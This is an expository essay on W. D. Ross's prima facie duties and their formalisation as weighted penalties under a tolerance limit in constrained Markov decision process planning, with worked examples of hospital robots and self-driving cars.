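# Ross's prima facie duties as weighted penalties with a tolerance limit in Markov decision process planning

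## Ross's duties and planning with Markov decision processes

W. D. Ross (1877–1971) was a Scottish philosopher who held that people have several basic moral duties, which can conflict, and that none of them always takes precedence. In 2021 Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, built a version of this view into a planner, a program that works out in advance what a machine should do in each situation it may meet. The planner uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It assigns a penalty to every neglected duty and accepts only plans whose expected total penalty stays within a limit.

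### Ross on conflicting duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) works from ordinary cases. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Ross is sure that this person may break the promise. Immanuel Kant had held that certain duties, including promise-keeping, admit no exception in favour of a duty such as relieving distress, which gives the wrong answer here. G. E. Moore, whose theory is Ross's main target, held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so the person may break the promise because doing so produces more good. Ross accepted this conclusion but rejected the explanation. On his account, the person has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to relieve distress, and in these circumstances the second is more of a duty than the first.

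Moore's mistake, as Ross saw it, was to treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of one's acts. They may also be one's creditors, spouses or friends, or people to whom one has made a promise, and each of these relations creates a duty of its own. Ross drew up a list of the main kinds, which he did not claim was complete or final:

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation.
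- Reparation: making up for one's own earlier wrongs.
- Gratitude: returning the services that other people have done one.
- Justice: upsetting or preventing a distribution of happiness that does not match what people merit.
- Beneficence: improving the condition of others in virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
- Self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others.

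Ross's list of duties is a loose classification. A few pages after giving it, he brings justice, beneficence and self-improvement together under one principle, producing as much good as possible. He keeps non-maleficence separate from beneficence because he thinks it is more binding. In general, he holds, it is wrong to kill one person to keep another alive. Real obligations also tend to combine several duties. The duty to obey the law, for instance, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from the promise implied by living there, and partly from the good the laws do.

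Ross called the items on his list prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as its being the keeping of a promise, that would make the act one's duty if it had no other morally significant feature. One's duty proper is what one ought to do once all the morally significant features have been weighed. Ross apologised for the Latin, which means "at first sight" and wrongly suggests that the duty may be only apparent. He meant that a promise gives a real reason to act, which remains real even when a weightier reason overrides it. Some later philosophers therefore prefer the term "pro tanto duty". Ross drew a comparison with physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, a deliberately untrue remark tends to be wrong because it is untrue, but whether it is actually right or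 wrong depends on its whole nature.

For Ross, the right act is the one that, among all those open to the agent, has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He allowed that a right act can have some prima facie wrongness, because he doubted that any act does good to one person without doing some harm to another. He gave no general ranking of the duties and left their relative weight, which he called stringency, to judgement in the particular case. He took the general principles to be self-evident, like mathematical axioms, but considered a verdict on a particular act to be only probable opinion. He compared reaching such a verdict to deciding whether a poem is beautiful on the whole, and thought that whoever acts on it takes a moral risk.

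A duty still has moral consequences when another duty outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress has done the right thing, but should feel, in Ross's words, "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction". They also have a duty to make up for the broken promise somehow to the person they made it to. This is not quite the duty of reparation on Ross's list, which rests on a wrongful act, since breaking the promise was right here. It seems to come from the promise itself, which still counts after being outweighed.

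Ross's best-known argument for all this uses numbers. Keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A. Some other act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, and in every other respect the consequences are equally good. On Moore's theory the agent must help B. Ross thinks it plain that a surplus of one unit does not release anyone from a promise, though a much larger surplus might. Nor does the answer change if the 1,001 units would go to A, in place of the particular benefit that the agent promised: the agent has a duty to do A good and a further duty to do A this specific service. (Ross assumes that good comes in definite amounts. He does not assume that anyone can measure them.)

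The obvious objection is that broken promises weaken the general trust on which commerce and much else depend, so the other consequences are never equal. Ross answers by including this harm in the calculation. Suppose keeping the promise adds x units of good by strengthening trust, breaking it loses y units by weakening trust, and the immediate benefit to B of breaking it is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as one likes. Breaking the promise still comes out ahead by z, so the theory again requires breaking it for a tiny gain. Ross adds the case of two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's confidence in promises, but Ross thinks the promise still binds.

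A reader might object that people do not really share Ross's reaction. Ross admits that he has no proof to offer anyone who lacks it, and asks such readers to reflect again. The example is still useful to someone designing a machine, because a program that only maximised total good would break the promise for one extra unit of good. If fidelity is to count, the designer has to represent it separately.

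### Markov decision processes

Ross's cases mostly concern a single choice between acts with known results, whereas a delivery robot or a self-driving car makes a series of choices, each of which has uncertain results and changes what the machine can do next. The form of MDP that Svegliato and colleagues use describes such a problem with a set of states, a set of actions, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state, the reward function scores each step by how well it serves the task, and the third function gives the probability of starting in each state.

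The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on earlier states or actions, as *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains. Ross's duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude all rest on past acts, so a designer who wants a promise to count has to include "has promised" in the description of the state.

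Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines along a corridor. It is either free to move or stuck, and the model looks like this:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | drive fast | 10 | Free or Stuck, each with probability 0.5 |
| Free | drive carefully | 6 | Free |
| Stuck | wait for help | 0 | Free |

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. There is only one decision here, so the two simplest policies are "always fast" and "always careful". To compare them, a planner adds up each policy's expected rewards over time, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future. Discounting makes earlier rewards count more than later ones and keeps the total finite when the process has no end. This example uses γ = 0.5, which is low for a real application but keeps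 the arithmetic short. A reward then counts in full now, half at the next step, and a quarter at the step after that.

The expected discounted total from a state is the value of that state under the policy π, and it obeys a simple recursion, in which r is the expected reward for the step and T the transition probability:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

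For "always careful", this gives V(Free) = 6 + 0.5 × V(Free), so V(Free) = 12. For "always fast", V(Free) = 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × V(Free) + 0.5 × V(Stuck)) and V(Stuck) = 0.5 × V(Free), so V(Free) = 16 and V(Stuck) = 8. "Always fast" is the better policy even though each fast drive has a 50% chance of leaving the robot stuck.

Trying every policy is practical with two states but soon becomes impractical as states are added. With three actions in each of twenty states, there are about 3.5 billion policies that assign one action to each state. Planners therefore use more efficient methods, of which linear programming lets a designer add ethical limits most directly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns whose values must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Standard software routinely solves such programs.

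A policy's action probabilities do not fit this form directly. If the robot drives fast with probability p whenever it is free, the value of starting in Free is (6 + 4p) / (0.5 + 0.125p). This is nonlinear in p because p affects both the immediate reward and the chance of being free to earn rewards later. The value becomes linear if the unknowns are instead the policy's occupancy measure, which records, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Under "always fast", starting from Free, the robot is free with probability 1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The occupancy for driving fast is therefore 1 + 0.25 + 0.1875 and so on, which comes to 1.6. Waiting has an occupancy of 0.4. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding gives 1.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 16, the same value as before.

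Value is linear in these new unknowns. Write x for the occupancy of driving fast, y for driving carefully and z for waiting. The planner maximises 10x + 6y, but it may not pick x and y freely, because the robot can act in a state only as often as it gets there. Two equations enforce this:

x + y = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5x + y + z)

z = 0.5 × 0.5x

In the first, the 1 stands for the start in Free, and the rest is the discounted traffic arriving from earlier steps. Together with the requirement that nothing be negative, the equations reduce the choice to a straight line of points running from x = 1.6, y = 0 ("always fast") to x = 0, y = 2 ("always careful"). The larger problem has the same shape. With μ(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s, and d(s′) for the probability of starting in s′, the planner maximises Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to one balance equation for each state s′:

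Σ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

The sum on the left runs over actions, the one on the right over states and actions.

Solving for occupancies instead of a policy loses nothing. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that every policy that depends only on the current state yields occupancies that satisfy the equations, and any occupancies that satisfy them yield such a policy. The probability of each action in a state is that action's occupancy divided by the total for the state. The allowed occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to the policies that never randomise. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

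### Adding limits

A constrained MDP adds other quantities, usually costs, and caps the expected discounted total of each. Each total is a weighted sum of occupancies, so each cap adds one linear inequality to the program. Suppose each fast move by the hospital robot drains an extra unit of battery charge, and the hospital caps the expected discounted drain at 0.8. "Always fast" would use 1.6. The new inequality is x ≤ 0.8, and the best allowed point is x = 0.8, y = 1, with a value of 14, halfway between the two original policies. Under the corresponding policy, the robot drives fast with probability 0.8 / 1.8, or 4/9.

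So the cap has introduced randomness into a problem that had none. This is typical. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than one that never randomises. The cap also holds only on average. Any run that starts with a fast move uses a full unit on that move, which exceeds the 0.8 allowed.

In the robot's case, each extra unit of drain the cap allows adds 2.5 units of value, until the cap no longer limits the policy. Economists call this rate a shadow price. Rawat computes one for a simulated factory whose emissions budget is 30% of what its most profitable policy would emit. The budget cuts the factory's best return from 273 to 186.4, and the shadow price is 1.20 per unit of emissions. The optimal policy under this budget randomises between clean and dirty energy in a single state.

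An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not. Tercan and Ozay (2025) study this drawback in detail in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If the hospital robot starts out stuck, for example, its first fast move comes a step later and counts half as much, so "always fast" uses exactly 0.8 and meets the cap. The best rule for driving in the corridor thus depends on where the robot started.

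Duties make claims on a machine's behaviour in Ross's sense, while easily counted quantities such as battery charge and emissions are not thought to. Duties can also conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines a conflict between two obligations as a state in which no available action satisfies both. In its example, an agent on a bridge must not push anyone off and must also rescue people in the water. A designer who follows Ross cannot forbid every neglect of a duty, because in such a state every action neglects one. The task is to build a planner that pursues a goal, such as delivering medicines or reaching an address quickly, while also taking account of several duties that can conflict.

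## How duties become penalties under one limit

An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest value. Svegliato and colleagues keep that aim but narrow the set of policies from which the planner may choose. Their ethically compliant autonomous system has three parts:

- The decision-making model, here an MDP, describes only the task. For a self-driving car it covers the map, the travel times and the chance of meeting pedestrians.
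- The ethical context holds the information that a moral judgement needs, such as which states amount to dangerous driving.
- The moral principle, ρ, is a function that takes a policy and uses the ethical context to classify it as moral or immoral.

The planner maximises value over the policies that ρ classifies as moral. Without ρ, it would find what Svegliato and colleagues call the optimal amoral policy. If ρ classifies that policy as moral, the restriction does not reduce the value achieved.

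Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein set out this design in a two-page 2020 paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, with duties as the only example. The 2021 paper adds two other ethical theories. For divine command theory, the ethical context is a list of forbidden states, and a moral policy has no chance of entering any of them. For virtue ethics, it is a set of journeys by a moral exemplar, and a moral policy takes only actions that the exemplar took in the same state. Both versions give absolute rules, whereas the duty version penalizes neglect without forbidding it.

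The moral principle judges whole policies, whereas Ross's duty proper concerns a particular act. The reason for the change is practical. Some earlier ethical robots used a governor, a module that checks each proposed action just before the robot takes it. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor considers only the immediate step. For example, it could let a car make a permissible turn onto a road where every available speed neglects some duty, and it could not then undo the turn. A planner that evaluates the whole policy can choose another road.

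### From duties to a linear constraint

For prima facie duties, the ethical context is a tuple (Δ, φ, τ), where Δ is the set of duties. The penalty function φ(δ, s) gives the positive penalty for neglecting duty δ in state s. The tolerance τ is the largest total penalty that a policy may have on average. The designer must also specify Δₛ, the subset of duties that count as neglected in each state s.

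The expected cumulative penalty J of a policy π obeys a recursion much like the one for value:

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′)]

The outer sum runs over next states s′ and the inner one over the duties neglected in s′. In words, the penalty to expect from s is the penalty on arrival in the next state plus whatever follows from there, averaged over the possible next states. A policy is moral if its average over starting states stays within the tolerance:

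Σ d(s) J(s) ≤ τ

In the 2020 paper's demonstration, a robot with two duties, Quiet Operation and Personal Space, crosses a library floor where it sometimes slips sideways. Suppose that stepping next to a reader neglects both duties, with penalties of 1 and 3. A short path that is certain to pass one reader has an expected penalty of J = 4. A longer path with two places where the robot has a 10% chance of slipping next to a reader has J = 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. A tolerance of 1 rules out the short path and allows the long one, although the robot may still disturb someone.

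The machine incurs a penalty when it enters a state that neglects a duty, so it incurs none for starting in such a state. Penalties add up across duties as well as over time. Neglecting two duties with penalties of 2 each counts the same as neglecting one with a penalty of 4, and because a single tolerance covers all duties, a machine that neglects one duty less can neglect another more. A designer who dislikes this could give each duty its own tolerance, which would add one constraint per duty. Multiplying every penalty and the tolerance by ten doesn't change what the machine may do. If there is a single duty whose penalty is always 4, a tolerance of 1 means that the machine may neglect it an average of at most 0.25 times.

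The linear program from the previous section has occupancies as its unknowns, so the planner needs the penalty condition in those terms. The derivation works outwards from the innermost sum:

1. Add φ(δ, s′) over the duties neglected in s′. This gives the penalty for arriving in s′.
2. Multiply by the transition probability T(s, a, s′) and add over next states. This gives the expected penalty from taking action a in state s once.
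3. Multiply by the occupancy μ(s, a) and add over all states and actions.

The result is a single inequality:

Σ μ(s, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ φ(δ, s′) ≤ τ

The constraint is linear in μ because everything else in it is known before the planner starts. In the hospital robot example, if a stuck robot blocks the corridor and the designer treats this as neglect of a duty with penalty 1, each fast drive has an expected penalty of 0.5, because driving fast leads to Stuck half the time. The other actions have no penalty. With x for the occupancy of driving fast, the constraint is 0.5x ≤ τ. A tolerance of 0.4 gives x ≤ 0.8, which is the same inequality as the battery cap, so it gives the same policy, with a value of 14.

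Svegliato and colleagues say that evaluating the constraint takes at most 3|S||A||S||Δ| + 1 operations, where |S|, |A| and |Δ| are the numbers of states, actions and duties. For 100 states, 5 actions and 2 duties this comes to 300,001, which is trivial for a computer. The number grows with the square of the number of states, but it is a worst case. On a road map most pairs of states have no direct transition, and a program can skip those. Solving the enlarged problem also remains practical. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that linear programming handles limits on expected costs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Moral principles that are not linear in the occupancies need harder, nonlinear methods, and Svegliato and colleagues mention utilitarianism and Kantianism as theories that might require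 them.

(Anyone implementing the published program should correct what looks like a slip in its objective. It adds up the rewards for all possible next states without multiplying them by their transition probabilities, although the value equation in the same paper includes those probabilities.)

### The discounting mismatch

The inequality differs from the condition on J because occupancies are discounted, while the published recursion for J has no discount factor. If the first action is at step 0, the linear program multiplies a penalty caused by the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 4 caused by the action at step 10 counts as 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.39. A policy that is certain to incur this penalty and no other therefore meets a tolerance of 2 in the linear program, even though its J is 4.

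The penalties are positive, so discounting can only shrink the total. The program therefore never rejects a policy that the definition would accept, but it can accept policies that are immoral under the definition. Discounting also makes neglect of a duty count for less the later it happens, so a planner will postpone neglect if it can gain by doing so. In the same example, the penalty of 4 fits within the tolerance from step 7 onwards, and at step 30 even a penalty of 40 would count as only about 1.7.

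Taking J literally causes a different problem when a task has no end. A hospital robot that always drives fast gets stuck again and again, so its undiscounted J is infinite. J is also infinite for any policy that keeps driving fast with a fixed positive probability, however small. No finite tolerance would allow these policies, but under the discounted constraint "always fast" has a total penalty of only 0.8. A car trip avoids this problem if the car is certain to arrive and neglects no duty once parked.

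The simplest repair is to put γ into the recursion for J, as is usual for constrained MDPs. Tercan and Ozay, for example, use one discount factor for both the reward and the constrained quantities. The definition and the program then agree, but the tolerance becomes a limit on discounted penalties, so neglecting a duty is still penalized less the later it happens. Ross gives no reason to think that a promise binds less because the occasion for breaking it is thirty steps away. For tasks that end, a better repair may be to remove discounting by using a model with start and goal states, such as the stochastic shortest path problem, which Svegliato and colleagues list among the alternatives to an MDP.

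Discounting only the reward is riskier. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent must reach a target state with certainty while minimising its discounted cost. Waiting has no cost, but moving does. The agent can always lower its discounted cost by making the move less likely at each step, which delays it on average, but never moving breaks the constraint, so no policy is optimal. The constraint concerns reaching a state, not accumulating penalties, but the example shows that combining a discounted objective with an undiscounted constraint is not always safe.

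A discount factor close to 1 makes the mismatch small for short tasks. With γ = 0.99, the penalty of 4 at step 10 counts as 3.62.

### Penalties in the reward or under a separate limit

A designer could avoid the extra constraint by multiplying the penalties by some weight, subtracting them from the reward, and solving an ordinary MDP. Svegliato and colleagues object that the effects are unpredictable, since a small change to the objective can produce a large change in behaviour. They also object that a single objective for task and ethics involves "incommensurable conversions" between them. By choosing the numbers, the designer decides how much task performance a neglected duty is worth, perhaps without noticing.

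An example with a single road is enough to test both reasons. Driving at normal speed takes 10 minutes and violates no duty. Driving at high speed takes 6 minutes and incurs a penalty of 4. The only decision is at step 0, so discounting has no effect.

Suppose the planner minimises travel time in minutes plus a weight w times the penalty. Normal speed scores 10 and high speed scores 6 + 4w, so the car speeds on every trip if w is below 1 and never speeds if w is above 1. At w = 1, both speeds and every random mixture of them score the same, so the objective doesn't determine how often the car should speed.

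Now suppose that the planner minimises minutes alone, subject to a tolerance. If the car speeds with probability p, its expected penalty is 4p and its average time is 10 − 4p minutes. With τ = 1, the best policy has p = 1/4 and averages 9 minutes. Other tolerances give other mixtures:

| Tolerance | Trips at high speed | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 |
| 1 | 25% | 9 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 |
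| 4 or more | all | 6 |

The first reason holds up well here. Raising the tolerance from 1 to 1.01 increases speeding from 25% to 25.25% of trips, whereas a change of similar size in the weight can take it from all trips to none. (A policy that speeds at random raises difficulties of its own, which belong with the choice of tolerance.)

The same jump occurs in problems other than this road. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between its two moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no weighting of the three goals singles out this solution. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is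 the most it can. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, all policies score equally. This happens in general because an ordinary MDP never requires a random policy. When a constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, the matching weighted problem must therefore have several optimal policies, including some that do not solve the constrained one.

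The weighted approach can still be good enough if the designer is content with one of the policies it can produce. Suppose there is a second road, on which high speed saves only 2 minutes for the same penalty of 4. A weight below 0.5 makes the car speed on both roads, a weight between 0.5 and 1 makes it speed only on the first, and a higher weight stops it speeding at all. The expected penalties are 8, 4 and 0 respectively. A designer who wants one of those figures can get it without a constraint, but only a tolerance reliably gives the figures in between.

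Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case for constraints in training neural networks. They note that for some problems, no weight can recover the constrained solution, even among ties. This objection applies only to non-convex problems, and MDP planning can be written as a linear program, which is convex. With the right weight, the constrained policy is at least among the tied optima. Their complaint about tuning applies only partly. In their example, searching for a weight that would leave half of a network's parameters at zero took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. For a small MDP, seven attempts might take a few seconds.

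The remaining argument from Ramirez and colleagues applies directly to duties. A stated limit is a claim about the system that people can check and contest, and they can see when it is relaxed. A weight has no such meaning on its own, so a designer can weaken a requirement by lowering its weight and regard this as routine tuning. For example, a regulator could dispute the claim that a car neglects careful driving at most once every four trips on average, but would find it much harder to dispute a weight of 0.97 on careful driving. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements and allow that penalties may suit softer preferences. Ross's duties are individually negotiable, and the formulation makes only the limit on their total penalty non-negotiable.

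### The implied exchange rate

Svegliato and colleagues' second reason holds only in part. On the single road with τ = 1, one more unit of tolerance saves one minute. This exchange rate between task and ethics equals the weight at which the weighted version's optimal policy changes. The designer never specified it, but the optimal policy behaves as though a unit of penalty were worth one minute, or a speeding trip four minutes. With two roads, the rate depends on the tolerance. The planner first uses the tolerance on the road where each unit saves one minute. Once the car is speeding on every trip along that road, each further unit saves only half a minute.

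The designer specifies the moral limit separately from the task cost, but the optimal policy still trades one against the other at some rate. An advantage of the constrained version is that the designer can inspect this rate. It is the shadow price of the moral constraint, which standard software reports when it solves the program. *Next Best Action* (2026), on planning a firm's customer incentives, includes the shadow price of a spending limit in an auditable rationale for the plan. A designer of an ethical planner could likewise show the rate to ethicists or to the people affected. If they were shocked that the policy accepts a speeding trip to save four minutes, the designer would have a reason to reconsider the tolerance.

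The two versions also respond differently when the task changes. Suppose congestion raises the time at normal speed from 10 minutes to 14, while high speed still takes 6. With a weight of 1.5, the car never speeds before the change, because 6 + 1.5 × 4 = 12 is more than 10. Afterward it always speeds, because 12 is less than 14. With τ = 1, it speeds on a quarter of trips in both cases, and only the exchange rate changes, from one minute per unit of penalty to two. This is a strong argument for the constraint when someone wants a predictable level of compliance.

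A fixed tolerance fits Ross less well, since he allowed that a large enough gain might release someone from a promise. With it, no gain in task value, however large, allows more neglect. That may be the right result if the time saved matters only to a commuter. If the car is carrying someone to hospital, Ross would count the delay as a moral consideration too. The designer would then have to represent it as a neglected duty with its own penalty, because a delay counted only in the reward affects which moral policy the planner picks, not which policies are moral.

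### The price of morality and unrealizable systems

Svegliato and colleagues measure the loss from compliance with the price of morality, ψ, which is the largest difference in any state between the values of the optimal moral and optimal amoral policies. On the single road with τ = 1, the moral policy averages 9 minutes and the amoral one takes 6, so the price of morality is 3 minutes. This is the total time the limit adds, whereas the exchange rate is the time saved by relaxing it slightly. In the 2020 library demonstration, the robot takes a longer route to stay quiet and keep its distance, and the price of morality is 12.7, or 15.2%.

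In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a 2021 follow-up, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein explain that they chose the largest difference over the mean, median or sum because it is conservative and does not average away a serious loss in a few states.

But the choice has a drawback when the planner uses occupancies. A state that the policy never reaches has zero occupancy, and Tercan and Ozay note that the policy's action there is then arbitrary. Suppose a car always starts from home and its moral policy never takes it near the harbour. The linear program does not determine how the car should drive there. If the software picks a bad action for the harbour, the largest loss may occur there, and the price of morality will then include a loss that the car never incurs. Giving every state a small probability of being the start would make every occupancy positive, but the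 moral principle averages J over the same starting states, so this could change which policies count as moral. Taking the largest difference only over states that the moral policy can reach seems safer.

The price can also be a poor guide to the effect of the tolerance. Raising the tolerance cannot lower the optimal value measured from the start, because every policy that was admissible before is still admissible, but this guarantee does not extend to the largest difference over all states. Nashed and colleagues simulated cars merging from two lanes into one, under principles modelled on the Golden Rule and on act utilitarianism. Raising the tolerance sometimes changed the policy without changing the price. They conclude that predicting exactly which policy a moral principle will produce is still hard, though they still think the method is better than modifying the reward. Their experiment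 did not include duties, but the observation qualifies the first argument for a separate limit, because a constraint limits the policy's average neglect without determining where the neglect will occur.

Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable when no policy satisfies its moral principle. When the principle is a set of duties, a designer can test for this by ignoring the task, treating the penalties as the only costs, and finding the policy with the lowest expected cumulative penalty. If that minimum exceeds τ, the system is unrealizable. For example, if normal speed on the single road also neglects a duty, perhaps because the car is carrying urgent medicine, and the penalty is 2, then the lowest possible penalty is 2 and no policy meets a tolerance of 1. If every policy risks entering a state where it must neglect some duty, no policy can meet a tolerance of zero.

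The 2021 paper advises developers in this position to reconsider the moral implications of the system, and perhaps to extend the decision-making model or adjust the ethical context if they judge it safe. Nashed and colleagues go further and count the possibility of failure as a benefit, because it makes developers ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. In one version of their merging problem, some states carried an extra risk of an accident. Under the Golden Rule principle, the planner found no policy for any tolerance below 0.5, so it stopped without returning an unsafe one. Under the utilitarian principle, the planner always returns a policy, because some action always has the highest total welfare.

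For Ross, an agent whose duties conflict always has a duty proper, even if every available act is partly wrong. Refusing to produce a policy makes sense before a car is built or a robot deployed, when people can still change the design or abandon it. Refusing is less useful when a machine is already operating and its circumstances have changed. The designer could have the machine fall back on the policy with the lowest expected penalty, which would come close to Ross's right act if the list of duties and penalties covered everything morally relevant.

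## Choosing the duties and defining when each is neglected

The linear constraint works with any list of duties, so before setting a penalty or a tolerance, the designer has to decide which duties to include and which states count as neglecting each one. Svegliato and colleagues made these decisions for a self-driving car that crosses a city by street, county road and highway. On each road, the car observes light or heavy pedestrian traffic and then picks a speed below, at or above the limit. It has two duties, smooth operation and careful operation, and the table shows which it neglects in each case.

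| Speed | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | smooth operation | neither |
| Normal | neither | careful operation |
| High | careful operation | careful operation |

In any traffic, there is a speed at which the car neglects neither duty, so the two duties never conflict. The only conflict is between careful operation and arriving early. The divine command version of the same car forbids exactly the states in which the car neglects careful operation, so in this example the duty version amounts to a list of forbidden states with an allowance for entering some of them.

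Careful operation is a narrow form of non-maleficence. Smooth operation has no clear counterpart among Ross's seven duties, though it might pass as beneficence towards passengers or the drivers behind. Fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice and self-improvement are missing, so the car has no duties arising from what it did on earlier roads, and it owes no one more than it owes a stranger. Pedestrians appear only as a level of traffic. Svegliato and colleagues describe their ethical frameworks as simplified, and the omissions may not matter much for a private car on a short trip. They would matter for a hospital robot that tells a nurse when her delivery will arrive, because fidelity includes keeping such commitments.

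### What the state has to record

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter that contains his list, holds that each duty rests on a "definite circumstance", which the planner's state has to include. For the hospital robot, one possible translation is:

| Duty | The state must record | The robot neglects the duty when |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | each open promise, its recipient and its deadline | a deadline passes before it keeps the promise |
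| Reparation | each wrong it has done and not yet put right | it passes up a chance to make amends |
| Gratitude | each favour it has received and not yet returned | it passes up a chance to return one |
| Justice | what each person has received and what each merits | it causes or ignores a mismatch between the two |
| Beneficence | who needs help, and what else it could have done | it does much less good than it could |
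| Self-improvement | its present skill or knowledge | it passes up useful practice or calibration |
| Non-maleficence | injuries, and whether it caused them | it injures someone |

A hospital would probably replace merit with medical need, which may be sensible but is no longer Ross's duty of justice. It is also unclear whether the robot or the hospital owes the promises and favours, though the MDP state has to contain them either way.

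Recording promises multiplies the number of states. If each of k promises can be open, kept or broken, there are 3ᵏ combinations, and each may occur with every original state. Five promises turn 100 states into 24,300, and ten turn them into 5.9 million. With 5 actions and 2 duties, five promises raise the worst-case number of operations for evaluating the moral constraint from 300,001 to about 17.7 billion. Deadlines also require a clock in the state, so a plan of sixty time steps can multiply the number of states by sixty. If the robot can make new promises along the way, each one needs a fourth status, "not yet made", and 3ᵏ becomes 4ᵏ.

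The designer needs far fewer states when promises are interchangeable. For ten identical deliveries, the state can record only how many are open, kept and broken, which gives 66 combinations instead of 59,049. But these counts leave out who is waiting. If the robot has already failed one nurse that morning and so owes her more than the others, the designer has to track her promise separately.

### Penalties for states reached, and only for neglect

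The published penalty function assigns a penalty based on the state that the machine enters, so two actions that lead to the same state receive the same penalty. This works for speeding, because speed is part of the state, but it works badly for beneficence. If the robot passes a patient who has dropped her call button and carries on to the pharmacy, it enters the state "at the pharmacy". It would enter the same state, and receive the same penalty, if nobody had needed help on the way.

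One remedy is to add the missed opportunity to the state. Another is to penalize the action in the state where the robot takes it, which needs no extra states and keeps the constraint linear, because each occupancy μ(s, a) is still multiplied by a fixed number. The designer then needs a rule for which actions neglect beneficence. The act-utilitarian principle that Nashed and colleagues tested on merging cars could supply one. It permits an action only if its expected total welfare is within a margin of the best available. Applied to a single duty, the same comparison would penalize an action that falls short instead of forbidding it.

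Lasting conditions cause a different error. A broken promise stays broken, so if the designer defines neglect as "some promise is broken", the robot incurs the penalty again at every later step. A single breach with a penalty of 4 then adds up to 40 over ten steps, before discounting. The designer can prevent this by penalizing a "just broken" status that lasts for one step. Repetition can also be useful, because a small recurring penalty that stops once the robot has made amends is a reasonable model of reparation.

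If penalties depend on outcomes, a robot can be penalised for bad luck. A robot that sets out in good time but gets stuck in a lift still breaks its promise. Ross would partly accept this, because he thought the rightness of an act depends on facts the agent may not know. He saw "much truth" in calling the right act a fortunate one, though he treated blame as a separate matter.

Another limitation is that the penalties count only neglected duties, whereas Ross weighs prima facie rightness against prima facie wrongness. Suppose one policy promises ten deliveries and makes nine, while another refuses every request. Only the first neglects fidelity, so a tight tolerance favours the second. Giving credit for kept promises would create the opposite problem, since the robot could gain by making promises that nobody needed. A better correction is to add beneficence to the list of duties, so that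 refusing a useful request also has a penalty.

### The Ethical MDP

*Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023) proposed a planner that does score both sides. The designer lists moral values, such as honesty or greed, and marks each as positive, negative or neutral. Every transition promotes each value, demotes it or doesn't affect it. Promoting a positive value counts as causing good, and demoting one counts as undoing good. Promoting a negative value counts as causing harm, and demoting one counts as repairing harm.

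The planner works in three rounds. It finds the actions that lead to the least harm, keeps those among them that lead to the most good, and uses the ordinary task reward only to choose among whatever is left. The harm score is:

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

Here ε is a small positive number. Without the last term, a policy that caused harm and then repaired all of it would score the same as one that caused none. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, illustrate the ranking with three policies. With ε = 0.1 and no discounting, their scores are:

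| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The planner ranks blue first, then green, then red, although red does the most good. Its treatment of repaired harm partly resembles Ross's view that making up for a broken promise does not cancel the breach. The strict order of the rounds does not fit Ross's view, because he considered non-maleficence more binding than beneficence but never held that the smallest harm outweighs any amount of good.

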